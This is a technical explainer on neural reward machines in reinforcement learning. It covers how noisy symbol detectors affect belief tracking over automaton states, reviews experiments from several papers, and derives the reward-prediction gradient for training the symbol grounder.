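The agent can threshold the symbols, which means taking the most likely symbol at each step and running the ordinary automaton on it. Alternatively, it can keep the full belief over states in memory and round only the copy that goes to the policy. The two methods can give different states. If three frames in a row give the pickaxe a probability of 0.3 and an empty cell 0.7, thresholding picks "empty" each time and the automaton stays in q0. With the second method, the belief in q1 climbs to 0.66 over the same frames, which makes q1 the most likely state.

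Either kind of rounding discards information that can change the best action. Suppose the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and comes to a fork. One path leads straight to the door, where this episode ends whether or not the agent has the pickaxe. The other first passes a second object, which is a pickaxe with probability 0.5, and the extra steps reduce the return by 0.1. The expected return from going straight to the door is 1 in q1 and 0 in q0, compared with 0.9 in q1 and 0.4 in q0 for the detour.

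| Belief in q1 (the rest is in q0) | Value of going straight | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.875 |

The detour is better whenever the belief in q1 is below 0.8, and a policy that receives the full belief can learn this. A policy that receives the rounded state gets q1 in both rows, so it has to treat them alike. If the two cases are equally common, it does best by always taking the detour, which averages 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the policy with the full belief.

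A neural network can take the belief directly as input, but a learner that stores its estimates in a table needs a finite number of entries. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) truncated each belief to a fixed number of decimals in an early version of their method and used the result to index the table. Even at one decimal place, there are 286 ways to divide a belief among four states.

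Instead of a machine state, some policies receive an encoding of the formula that remains to be satisfied. But rewriting the formula after each step requires definite symbols, and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) points out that the procedure cannot use probabilities.

### How errors accumulate

If the machine has an absorbing state, a single detection error can leave it in the wrong state permanently. Suppose the agent uses thresholding, and the detector falsely reports lava in 1% of frames, independently in each frame. One false report moves the machine to q3, where it stays. The chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

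The problem remains with the full belief. A grounder that gives lava a probability of 0.01 in every frame moves 1% of the remaining belief into q3 at each step. After 100 safe steps, the belief in failure is again 0.63, although lava was never the most likely symbol. Thresholding would do better here because it would ignore the small probabilities.

If the environment ends the episode at the moment of failure, an episode that is still running cannot be in q3. The designer can therefore set the q3 entry to zero after each update and rescale the others to sum to 1. This does not correct for a falsely detected pickaxe, since the episode continues in both q0 and q1.

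The belief update can also go wrong when the grounder's errors persist from frame to frame. It treats the uncertainty at each step as independent, but successive frames often show the same object. Suppose the agent waits on a cell where the grounder assigns probability 0.3 to a pickaxe and 0.7 to an empty cell. The belief in q1 should stay at 0.3, because the cell's contents are the same in every frame. The update instead gives 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k frames, as if each frame were a new chance of finding a pickaxe.

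| Frames spent on the object | Computed belief in q1 | Correct belief in q1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The update also cannot undo an earlier change in belief that later evidence shows was wrong. Suppose the first frame is foggy, so the grounder gives the pickaxe a probability of 0.5 and half the belief moves from q0 to q1. The fog then clears to show an empty cell. The belief in q1 should fall to 0, but only the door and lava lead out of q1, and the agent has met neither. No grounder output for the second frame can move that 0.5 back to q0. Li and colleagues use a counterexample of this form to prove that, under partial observation, no detector can make the update correct in general.

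They call the update independent belief updating. The neural reward machine uses the same recursion, and they list its 2023 version among the similar methods. The weakness disappears when the grounder is both certain and right, because the belief is then exact. A perfect grounder is possible if the observation shows everything relevant, but a grounder still in training is neither certain nor right. Under partial observation, even the best possible grounder has to output probabilities between 0 and 1.

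### Experiments with noisy detectors

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) tests the effect of detector errors in a small mining game. A robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, where the episode ends. It gets a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.05 for each move, so digging everywhere is a poor plan. The robot knows its position but relies on a hand-made detector to tell whether it has found gold. The experimenters could adjust the detector's error from zero upwards. In one version its readings were somewhat uncertain for every square, and in the other it was wrong about a single worthless square.

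Thresholding worked well while the errors were small, but failed as soon as one square crossed the threshold and got the wrong label. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot repeatedly dug in the same square to raise its belief. A corrected version, which treated repeated digs in one square as giving the same result, was much more robust. But that correction requires the agent to recognise when it is back in the same place, which is easy on a grid of numbered squares but difficult with camera images.

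Li and colleagues therefore proposed predicting the machine state directly. They train a recurrent network on the true machine states to read the history of observations and actions and output a probability for each machine state. The network can learn that ten looks at the same object count as one. The 2022 paper calls this reward machine state modelling, and the 2024 paper calls a more general form temporal dependency modelling.

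The 2024 experiments compared direct prediction with thresholding and with independent updating in the mining game and three harder environments. In Traffic Light, the agent drives through an intersection to fetch a package and returns home. Its camera faces forwards, so the agent cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. Running a red light brings a delayed penalty. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot has to enter the kitchen to find out which are. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car reads the name of a colour and must touch the pillar of that colour, then enter a portal.

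For the three harder environments, Li and colleagues trained the detectors and state predictors on 2,000 episodes each, labelled with the true propositions and machine states. They trained the policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that learns from fresh batches of the agent's own experience. The table shows how the policies behaved with each kind of state estimate.

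| | Thresholding | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | digs in a worthless cell, then goes to the depot | digs in the same cells repeatedly | digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | wanders about outside the kitchen | does the chores |
| Colour Matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

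The failure in Traffic Light comes from rounding. When the agent reverses, the probability that the light is red is usually below one half, so thresholding registers no violation. In Kitchen, the cause is the independence assumption. After ten steps outside the kitchen, independent updating gives a probability of 0.98 that a given chore is done and about 0.95 that all three are, while the correct values are still 1/3 and 1/27.

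Thresholding succeeded in Kitchen partly by luck. It rounded each 1/3 down to "not done", which was inaccurate but gave the robot a reason to go in and look. The policy can also make up for a weak estimate. In Colour Matching, the detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the agents drove closer. On recorded runs of a random policy, which did not avoid the ambiguous positions, only direct prediction tracked the machine state accurately.

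More data would not have fixed the two failures. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the detectors on the policy's own experience to check that the difficulty remained with virtually unlimited data. The agent using direct prediction learned about as fast as one that knew the true machine state, and reached similar returns. A recurrent policy without machine state made little progress in any of the environments.

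A good state estimate makes a recurrent policy easier to learn, and a bad one can make it harder, even though the policy has access to the whole history and could work out the machine state for itself. This helps explain that last result, which may seem odd. Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector doesn't change the best achievable behaviour of a policy that sees the full history, because the detector's outputs are computed from that history.

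However, direct prediction needs the true machine states as training labels, and the neural reward machine is meant for cases where nobody can supply them. The predictor also works for only one automaton, whereas a symbol detector can serve any task that uses the same symbols and can come from another project. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general model, about the colour of a cell in a rendered image, and found it nearly as effective in Traffic Light as a detector trained for the purpose.

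### Noisy labels without a perfect teacher

Parać and colleagues worked without true labels for the symbols. Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the automaton but tracks the machine state by independent updating. In their experiments, each symbol has a sensor that either fires or does not, with known error rates. The agent converts the reading into a probability using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the symbol is.

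A sensor's detection is weaker evidence when the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When it detects coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 0.65, because a false alarm could occur in any of the other 106 cells.

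If the agent stays in that cell and the sensor fires twice more, the belief that it has coffee rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues present this as overestimation, since the agent has learned nothing new. The update would be wrong even if the sensor's errors were independent between readings. If the sensor fires once and then doesn't fire on the next reading in the same cell, the two readings cancel. The probability of coffee should then return to its starting value of 2/108, or about 0.02, but the update leaves it at 0.65.

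The 2024 version stored its policy in a table, while the 2026 version passed the belief vector to a PPO policy. The experiments for both versions varied how much a sensor's detection could be trusted. In the 2026 experiments, a detection was correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8, and in the main tests only the sensor for the first subgoal was noisy. The office tasks were to deliver coffee, to deliver coffee and mail, and to visit four locations in order. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a hand-written automaton, except on the four-location task at probability 0.8, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. It also solved three tasks in a continuous environment, where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a set order.

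A baseline called ISA gave its policy a one-hot machine state computed directly from the noisy readings. It did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with noise. This comparison favours the belief vector but does not isolate its effect, because ISA also learns its automaton from the noisy readings as if they were correct.

A narrower test replaced only the belief update with thresholding. When detections were correct with probability 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 gave good results, but at 0.9 the agent rejected every detection and learned nothing. Parać and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024. A well-chosen threshold can therefore be good enough with such simple sensors, but choosing it requires knowing how reliable the sensors are. The belief update needs no threshold, but it does need calibrated probabilities.

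Parac and colleagues write that overestimation had minimal practical impact in their experiments. That is plausible for navigation tasks, in which an agent gains little by standing still, whereas the robot in Kitchen could lose almost nothing by wandering. But in one of their tests, with all three relevant sensors noisy in the coffee task, the agent with the correct hand-written automaton did worse than the one with a learned automaton. Small probabilities of coffee and office added up over the episode and moved belief into the success state. The program ends an episode once the belief in the two final states reaches one half, so some episodes stopped too early. The learned automaton happened to move belief there more slowly.

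Prob-IRM also computes its training reward from the belief. At each step, the policy receives the increase in the belief in success minus the increase in the belief in failure. Over an episode, ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. A false detection that raises the belief in success therefore earns as much reward as a real one. Li and colleagues and Umili and colleagues instead train the agent on the environment's own rewards, so it has no incentive to produce false detections.

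The test closest to a neural reward machine used trained classifiers as sensors, so the errors came from imperfect recognition. The classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 for the decorations that the agent must avoid to 0.95 for the mail. Neither the learned nor the hand-written automaton led to the best possible performance on the coffee task, though the learned one was only slightly worse.

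### When the grounder keeps changing

In most of these experiments, the detector is fixed before the policy starts to learn. In a neural reward machine, the grounder starts with random weights and improves alongside the policy, so the same images produce different beliefs at different points in training.

Early in training, the belief can be almost meaningless. If an untrained grounder gives each of the four symbols a probability of 0.25, then after ten steps the belief is about (0.001, 0.005, 0.247, 0.747), wherever the agent has been. The policy's input then indicates that the task has almost certainly ended. Once the grounder has learned to recognise the objects, ten steps through empty cells give a belief of (1, 0, 0, 0).

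This is a problem for off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning with a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm trains on repeatedly. Each stored step contains the beliefs before and after the action, as the grounder computed them at the time. Suppose that early in training, the grounder labels the pickaxe as a door and the door as a pickaxe. The agent walks to the pickaxe and then to the door, and the environment gives a reward of +1. Because the labels are swapped, the machine stays in q0 at the pickaxe and moves to q1 at the door. The buffer now contains a step that enters the door in q0 with a reward of +1.

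Once the grounder's error is corrected, that step is wrong. Training on it leads the agent to go straight to the door without the pickaxe, until the algorithm removes the step from the buffer.

Counterfactual experience makes the grounder's errors more harmful because it copies each one into every non-final state. If the grounder misclassifies an empty cell as lava, the method generates one false failure for q0 and another for q1, each with a reward of −1 that the environment never gave.

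On-policy algorithms largely avoid stale beliefs. In the Traffic Light and Kitchen experiments, PPO collected 32,768 steps, trained on them in eight passes and then collected a new batch. As long as the grounder stays fixed while the algorithm collects and uses a batch, every belief in it comes from the same grounder. The policy's weights still reflect older beliefs, so a sudden change in the grounder can temporarily lower performance. The 2024 version of Prob-IRM was an extreme case. Whenever it learned a new automaton, the belief's entries changed meaning, so Parać and colleagues discarded the policy and started again, and the learning curves fell sharply.

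On-policy methods throw data away. They also can't use counterfactual experience in its usual form, which needs an off-policy learner. These are considerable drawbacks in environments where experience is hard to collect.

Alternatively, the algorithm can keep the replay buffer but recompute the beliefs. The buffer then stores each episode's images, actions and rewards in order. When the algorithm needs a belief, it runs the current grounder on the episode's images and repeats the belief updates from the first step. Umili and colleagues already store sequences of observations and rewards to retrain the grounder at regular intervals, so they would only have to add the actions. The environment's rewards remain valid, but the algorithm must also recompute any rewards that came from the automaton.

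Recomputation has to start at the beginning of the episode, since the agent may have picked up the pickaxe a hundred steps earlier. The buffer must therefore keep whole episodes, and running the grounder takes almost all of the computation. Refreshing a buffer of one million images after every 10,000 environment steps takes an average of 100 grounder evaluations per environment step. Recomputing only what the algorithm samples doesn't necessarily take less computation. If the algorithm draws 256 single steps from different 200-step episodes, the grounder has to process about 100 images for each, or roughly 26,000 in total. Sampling whole episodes needs only one evaluation per sampled step, but the steps in a batch then resemble one another, which makes the updates noisier.

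A small grid with fixed objects requires almost none of this computation. Each agent position has only one image, so the grounder has to run just once per cell after each change.

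## Training through the unrolled state sequence

When the machine replays a stored episode, it also predicts a reward at every step. The symbol grounder learns from the difference between these predictions and the true rewards, which the environment has already supplied, so nobody has to label images of objects such as pickaxes.

### The reward-prediction loss

Umili and colleagues record each episode as a sequence of observations and a sequence of rewards. To train the grounder, they replay the observations through the machine, which gives a reward distribution b_t R at every step. The actions play no part, because the machine's state depends only on what the agent observed. The loss is the cross-entropy between predicted and observed rewards:

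L = −Σ_t ln P_t(r_t),

where r_t is the observed reward at step t and P_t(r_t) is the probability that the machine gave it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.42 adds 0.868, and 0.01 adds 4.6.

Cross-entropy treats rewards as categories rather than amounts. If the true reward is +1, the loss depends only on the probability assigned to +1, not on how the remaining probability is split between 0 and −1. In the handwritten-digit tests, each sequence had one label, for its final output, but here every step has a reward. A 30-step episode therefore contributes 30 terms to the loss, though most of the rewards may be zero.

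### Backpropagation through time

We can trace how the loss reaches the grounder by unrolling the machine, which means drawing a separate copy of its calculation for each step. The beliefs b_0, b_1, b_2 and so on form a chain. At each link, a copy of the grounder maps that step's image to the symbol probabilities p_t, which feed into the chain. Each link also has a reward prediction with its own loss term. All copies of the grounder share the same weights.

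An image can therefore affect the loss at its own step directly, but it affects the loss at later steps only through the belief, which consists of four numbers in the running task. Backpropagation through time applies the chain rule to this graph from the last step to the first.

Let g_t be the gradient of the whole loss with respect to b_t, written as a column with one entry per machine state. Each entry measures how much the loss would change if that state had slightly more belief. Let ℓ_t be the part that comes directly from the reward at step t. Its entry for state q is −R[q, r_t] / P_t(r_t), so it is negative for states that pay the observed reward and zero for the others. At the last step T, nothing comes later, so g_T = ℓ_T. Going backwards from there,

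g_{t−1} = ℓ_{t−1} + Σ_j p_t[j] T_j g_t.

The product T_j g_t looks up, for each old state, the gradient of the state that symbol j leads to. The sum averages these over the symbols. The gradient on the probability of symbol j at step t is

∂L/∂p_t[j] = b_{t−1} T_j g_t,

which combines the states the machine may have been in with what symbol j would have done in each.

The softmax requires one more step. Its inputs, called logits, are the numbers that the grounder's last layer produces before they become probabilities. Raising one probability lowers the others, so the gradient on logit k compares symbol k with the average:

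∂L/∂x_t[k] = p_t[k] · (∂L/∂p_t[k] − Σ_j p_t[j] ∂L/∂p_t[j]).

Ordinary backpropagation continues from the logits into each copy of the grounder. The copies share weights, so the training program sums their gradients.

### The running example, backwards

In the earlier two-step episode, the grounder assigned pickaxe, door, lava and empty the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) at step 1 and (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2) at step 2, so the probability of success was 0.42. If the environment gives a reward of +1 at step 2 and the loss covers only that reward, the loss is −ln 0.42 = 0.868.

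Only q2 has reward +1, so g_2 = (0, 0, −1/0.42, 0) = (0, 0, −2.381, 0). At step 2, the door is the only symbol that moves belief into q2. It moves the 0.7 that was in q1, so its gradient is 0.7 × (−2.381) = −1.667. The other three symbols have gradient 0 because b_1 has no belief in q2 that they could keep there. The weighted average of the four gradients is 0.6 × (−1.667) = −1, and the softmax formula gives logit gradients of (0.1, −0.4, 0.1, 0.2). Gradient descent subtracts these, so it raises the door's logit and lowers the other three.

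Going back one step gives g_1 = (0, −1.429, −2.381, 0), because q1 leads to q2 with probability 0.6 and q2 leads only to itself. The machine started in q0, from which only the pickaxe leads to q1, so the gradient on the pickaxe is −1.429 and the gradients on the other symbols are again 0. The logit gradients at step 1 are (−0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The reward at the door therefore raises the probability that the grounder assigns to the pickaxe one step earlier.

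### What the gradient means

Each logit gradient above is the grounder's probability for a symbol minus that symbol's probability given the reward. The reward +1 at step 2 is possible only if the first symbol was the pickaxe and the second was the door. Given that reward, the probabilities of the four symbols are therefore (1, 0, 0, 0) at step 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0) at step 2. Subtracting these from the grounder's outputs gives gradients of (−0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) at step 1 and (0.1, −0.4, 0.1, 0.2) at step 2.

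This holds for any single reward term. The machine's probability for a reward r is a weighted sum over the symbols at an earlier or equal step:

P(r) = Σ_k p[k] · P(r | symbol k at that step).

The derivative of −ln P(r) with respect to p[k] is −P(r | k)/P(r). Multiplied by p[k], this is minus the posterior probability of symbol k, meaning its probability once the reward is known, by Bayes' rule. The posteriors sum to 1, so the average in the softmax formula is always −1, and the formula reduces to

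logit gradient = predicted probability − posterior probability.

The formula is the same for an image with a human label, except that the posterior is replaced by 1 for the correct symbol and 0 for the others. In effect, the machine uses the reward to label every image in the episode, though the labels can be uncertain. The table shows the labels and gradients for each possible reward at step 2.

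| Reward at step 2 | Step 1 posterior | Step 1 gradient | Step 2 posterior | Step 2 gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.10, −0.40, 0.10, 0.20) |
| 0 | (0.54, 0.23, 0, 0.23) | (0.16, −0.13, 0.10, −0.13) | (0.23, 0.31, 0, 0.46) | (−0.13, 0.29, 0.10, −0.26) |
| −1 | (0.37, 0.05, 0.53, 0.05) | (0.33, 0.05, −0.43, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.32, 0.53, 0.11) | (0.05, 0.28, −0.43, 0.09) |

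A reward of 0 is also informative because it rules out the sequence "pickaxe, then door" and lava at both steps. The grounder therefore assigns a lower probability to each of them.

This identity was already known for hidden Markov models, which are used to infer a sequence of unseen states from visible outputs. The "forward-backward" algorithm has long been used to compute such posteriors, and Eisner (2016) pointed out in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop* that it is a form of backpropagation. *From Derivatives to Exact Sequence Substitution Effects in Dynamic Programming* (2026) works through the same derivation for models of biological sequences. Differentiating the total probability gives the standard backward recursion. Multiplying a derivative by its parameter and dividing by the total probability gives the expected number of times the model used that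 parameter. Automatic differentiation can therefore compute the posteriors for a neural reward machine without special inference code.

The same backward pass yields gradients for the transition matrices if the designer chooses to train them. For one reward term and a softmax at temperature 1, the gradient on a transition's parameter is one count minus another. The first is the expected number of times the transition is taken under the model's transition probabilities, given how often the machine was in the old state with that symbol. The second is the number of times it was taken, as inferred from the reward. When the task is known, the matrices stay frozen and the program ignores these gradients.

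### Several rewards at once

With more than one reward, the gradients from the separate terms add up. This differs from working out the symbols from all the rewards together, and the difference can matter.

Suppose the rewards in the two-step episode are 0 and then −1. The lava must have been at step 2, since lava at step 1 would have made the first reward −1. But the loss has a separate term for each reward, and neither term takes the other reward into account. The term for −1 gives lava a posterior of 0.53 at step 1, as in the table, and contributes −0.43 to the gradient for the lava logit at that step. The term for 0 contributes +0.10. The sum is −0.33, so gradient descent raises the predicted probability of lava in the first image, even though the two rewards together rule out lava there.

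The error is temporary. The true symbols still give a loss of zero, and in this example the gradient changes sign once the grounder assigns lava at step 2 a probability above 0.44. Until then, the grounder learns something false about the first image.

A hidden Markov model avoids the problem by multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the output seen at that step. A neural reward machine could do the same in training by multiplying the belief in each state, after each update, by the probability that the state gives the observed reward. This removes every state inconsistent with that reward. The total belief left at the end is the joint probability of all the rewards, and its negative logarithm can serve as the loss. In the example, this would attribute the error entirely to the second image. Umili and colleagues' recursion does not include this multiplication.

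### How far the signal travels

Recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. At each step backwards, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by a matrix of derivatives. Bengio and Frasconi's *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models* summarises an earlier result about the size of that matrix. If its size is below 1, the network can store information reliably, but gradients shrink exponentially as they propagate backwards. If it is above 1, gradients can propagate backwards, but the network becomes unstable and loses what it stored.

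The automaton layer cannot enlarge a gradient as it passes back. The matrix for one step, Σ_j p_t[j] T_j, is row-stochastic, meaning its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1. Each entry of the new gradient is therefore a weighted average of the old entries, which cannot exceed the largest of them in magnitude, plus that step's own loss term.

The gradient can still start out large. If the machine gave the observed reward a probability of 0.001, an entry of ℓ_t can be −1,000. At the logits, however, each reward contributes a difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1 in either direction. These contributions add up, and in a 100-step episode the first image receives them from all 100 rewards and the last image from only one.

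Averaging cannot make the gradient's entries explode, but it can make them equal. If every entry of g_t equals c, then every symbol at step t also has gradient c, and the softmax formula gives every logit a gradient of 0. Learning therefore depends on differences between the states' entries. Bengio and Frasconi show that repeated averaging tends to remove these differences, until the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1). They multiplied random, fully connected transition matrices for eight states, and after four steps the rows of the product were nearly identical.

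The effect depends on how certain the grounder is. Suppose the first image shows an object that the grounder can't identify, so it assigns each symbol a probability of 0.25. The agent then crosses some empty cells, and in each cell the grounder assigns a small probability ε to each of pickaxe, door and lava. At the last step the grounder outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2), and the environment gives a reward of +1. The table shows the posterior probability that the first object was the pickaxe, using only the final reward.

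| Empty cells in between | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

With ε = 0.1, five empty cells are enough to lose most of the credit, because a pickaxe supposedly passed on the way could also account for the reward. The posterior levels off at 0.5 instead of returning to 0.25, because success and failure are separate absorbing states that averaging cannot merge, and starting from q1 rather than q0 still doubles the chance of ending in success.

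Bengio and Frasconi conclude that transition probabilities close to 0 and 1 reduce the problem. A loaded automaton has such probabilities in its table, so the averaged matrices become nearly deterministic as the grounder becomes certain. A machine that must learn its transitions starts without this advantage. When Bengio and Frasconi trained almost fully connected hidden Markov models on sequences whose endings depended on their beginnings, only 1 of 160 attempts reached a good solution. Models with more states and sparser connections did much better.

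A designer can also lose the advantage by loading 0s and 1s and leaving the softmax at temperature 1. The resulting random jumps multiply the differences between the gradient's entries by at most 0.30 per step, so at most about six millionths of those differences remain after ten steps. At temperature 0.5, less than 1% remains. At 0.1, the softmax barely shrinks the differences.

### Merging and absorbing states

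Differences can also disappear when everything is certain, because the transition table merges states. The pickaxe leads to q1 from both q0 and q1. After a definite sighting of the pickaxe, no later reward depends on whether the agent had already visited one, so later rewards can't help the grounder decide whether it had. This is expected, since the task doesn't depend on the earlier visit.

Absorbing states cause more trouble. Once all of the belief is in q2 or q3, every symbol leaves it there, so later images receive no gradient. This is harmless if the episode really is over. But with an untrained grounder that gives every symbol a probability of 0.25, almost all of the belief moves into these states within ten steps, wherever the agent goes.

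Suppose the agent then steps into lava at step 11 and receives −1. The machine already gave failure a probability of 0.75, so the reward is expected. The posterior for lava at step 11 is 0.2515, and the logit gradient is −0.0015. If the agent had stepped into lava at step 1, the gradient would have been −0.75, about 500 times as large.

The gradients from the ten earlier zero rewards must correct this first. Each zero contradicts the belief that the episode is over, and adds 0.25 to the gradient on lava for every image up to that point. As training lowers the probability of lava on ordinary cells, less of the belief moves to the state where the episode is over, and the reward at step 11 begins to matter. Conditioning the belief on the observed rewards, as a hidden Markov model does, would remove the delay. After ten zeros, only q0 and q1 would remain, and the gradient on lava at step 11 would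 be −0.75 from the start of training.

### Which loss trains which part

The reward-prediction loss trains the grounder. The policy learns from a separate reinforcement learning loss. Umili and colleagues use A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, which trains two networks. The critic estimates the expected return from the current observation and belief. The actor is the policy, and its loss for an action a is

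−A · ln π(a | s, b),

where A, the advantage, is the amount by which the action turned out better than the critic expected. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely. With images, the network that extracts features for the actor and critic has nearly the same structure as the grounder but its own weights.

The belief is differentiable, so one could also backpropagate the policy's loss through it into the grounder. Umili and colleagues train the grounder only on the reward-prediction loss, which makes sense because that loss compares each output with a known answer. Without such an answer, the policy's loss could turn the belief into any memory that helps the current policy, even if the "door" symbol no longer corresponds to a door.

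In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, the program rewrites the task's formula using the grounder's most likely symbol, and the policy receives an encoding of the result. Taking the most likely symbol blocks the gradient, so the policy's loss cannot train the grounder. If the pickaxe has a probability of 0.70 and a small change in the grounder's weights raises it to 0.71, the chosen symbol stays the same, so the derivative is 0. At the point where the chosen symbol changes, the change is abrupt, so the derivative does not exist.

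While the agent acts, the program uses the grounder to pick one symbol per step. For training, it builds a neural reward machine from the task's formula, replays the episode with the grounder's full probabilities, and backpropagates the reward-prediction loss. The network that encodes formulas comes from a third round of training, in a toy environment where each action simply produces a symbol, and freezing that network afterwards worked best.

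### The alternating schedule

The two kinds of training take turns. With the settings that Umili and colleagues published in 2024, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Load the task's transition and reward matrices and freeze them. Give the grounder, actor and critic random weights.
2. Start an episode with the belief in the initial state, and let the policy act on each new observation and the updated belief.
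3. After every 5 steps, update the actor and critic with A2C.
4. At the end of the episode, store its observations and rewards.
5. After every 120 episodes, train the grounder on stored episodes for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the data, with the reward-prediction loss.
6. Continue until the agent has completed 10,000 episodes.

The optimiser is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0004. The A2C loss weights the actor's part by 0.3 and the critic's by 0.5, and includes an entropy term with weight 0.0001 to encourage varied actions. The grounder has three fully connected layers when the observation is a pair of coordinates, and two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones when it is an image of 64 by 64 pixels.

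This schedule allows 83 rounds of grounder training. The grounder doesn't change between rounds, so the policy has 120 episodes to adapt to each version of the belief. During the first 120 episodes, the policy acts on the output of a grounder with random weights.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* alternates in the same way and uses the same learning rate, but trains the matrices together with the grounder. It applies a temperature of 0.5 to both the matrices and the grounder's softmax. Dividing the grounder's outputs by 0.5 before the softmax doubles each logit's gradient for the same probabilities.

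The method with rewritten formulas trains its policy with PPO, in batches of 2,048 steps. The grounder has a higher learning rate than the policy (0.001 against 0.0003) and trains on a buffer of selected episodes. The program stores every episode that contains a nonzero reward. It also stores an all-zero episode if the grounder's symbols led the formula to "satisfied" or "violated", because at least one of those symbols must have been wrong. It discards the other all-zero episodes, which carry little information.

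### The grounder and the policy depend on each other

The grounder learns from episodes generated by the policy, which chooses its actions using the grounder's predictions. Umili and colleagues point out that the early episodes are poor because the policy starts out random.

Early episodes tend to be less informative in larger environments. In the three-cell corridor from the first section, a random agent completes the task in only seven steps on average. In a corridor of 21 cells, with the pickaxe and the door at the ends and the agent starting in the middle, the shortest route takes 30 steps and a random agent needs 700 on average. If episodes end after 100 steps, almost none of the early ones will contain a +1, and a grounder can't learn which object completes the task from episodes where the agent doesn't complete it.

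Dewidar and Umili suggest in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* that their method's lead over recurrent networks is larger on tasks with something to avoid because penalties arrive sooner. A random agent soon finds the lava and immediately receives the −1, which leaves few other images that could explain the penalty. This explanation fits the mathematics, but their experiments compare whole tasks and do not isolate credit assignment. Early penalties also carry a risk, because a policy that learns to avoid lava before it has found the door may stop exploring, and then the grounder gets no new examples of the objects it still needs to identify.

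The dependence can also correct mistakes, because the rewards come from the environment, not the machine, so acting on a mistake can produce evidence against it. Suppose the grounder identifies object A as the pickaxe, but the pickaxe is actually object B. A policy that follows this belief goes to A and then to the door, and receives a reward of 0. If the grounder already recognises the door, that reward lowers the posterior probability that the image of A shows the pickaxe to 0.

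The correction fails if the agent always passes both objects on its way to the door. Suppose the grounder assigns a probability of 0.3 that A is the pickaxe and 0.1 that B is, with the rest on "empty", and the agent visits A, B and the door and receives +1. The posteriors rise to 0.81 for A and 0.27 for B. The push on A is three times as strong because the calculation starts from the grounder's current probabilities. If B is the real pickaxe, repeating the episode makes the grounder more confident in the wrong answer. Only a route that passes one object and not the other would tell them apart, and the policy may never take one.

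## What rewards can and cannot teach about symbols

Rewards cannot correct some mistakes about symbols, whichever route the agent takes. If the task is to visit a pickaxe and a door in either order, a grounder that swaps the two names predicts the right reward in every episode. Other mistakes disappear with more experience, at a rate that depends partly on how often the reward changes.

### Sparse and dense reward

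Umili and colleagues use the example of a grid with a pickaxe, a door, a lava cell and a gem, in which the agent must visit the pickaxe, the door and the lava in any order. The five symbols are these four items and the empty cell. The machine has eight states, one for each combination of the three targets that the agent may already have visited. A sparse reward is 1 in the state where the agent has visited all three targets and 0 in the other seven.

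Suppose the agent sees five different images: the pickaxe, an empty cell, the door, another empty cell and the lava. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The last image must show one of the three targets, because only a target leads into the final state, but nothing indicates which one. The other two targets must be somewhere among the first four images, but the reward does not show where. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to label five images with five symbols, and 330 of them predict these rewards perfectly. (The last image can be any of the three targets. For each choice, 110 labellings of the first four images include both of the other targets and leave out the last one.)

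A dense reward also depends on the machine's distance from success, which is the fewest transitions it still needs to get there. This divides the eight states into four reward levels.

| Targets visited | Number of machine states | Distance from success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the same episode, the reward now rises at the first, third and fifth images, so each must show a new target. The other two images must show a gem, an empty cell or a target the agent has already visited. That leaves 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 1 = 72 labellings instead of 330.

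The difference between sparse and dense reward is larger when the agent fails. Under sparse reward, every reward in a failed episode is zero, and a grounder that labels every image "empty" predicts this perfectly. Such episodes give the grounder weak feedback, but they do give some, because each zero rules out the labellings that predict success. Umili and colleagues write that they give no feedback, which is slightly too strong. Under dense reward, the reward still rises twice in a failed episode that reaches two of the targets.

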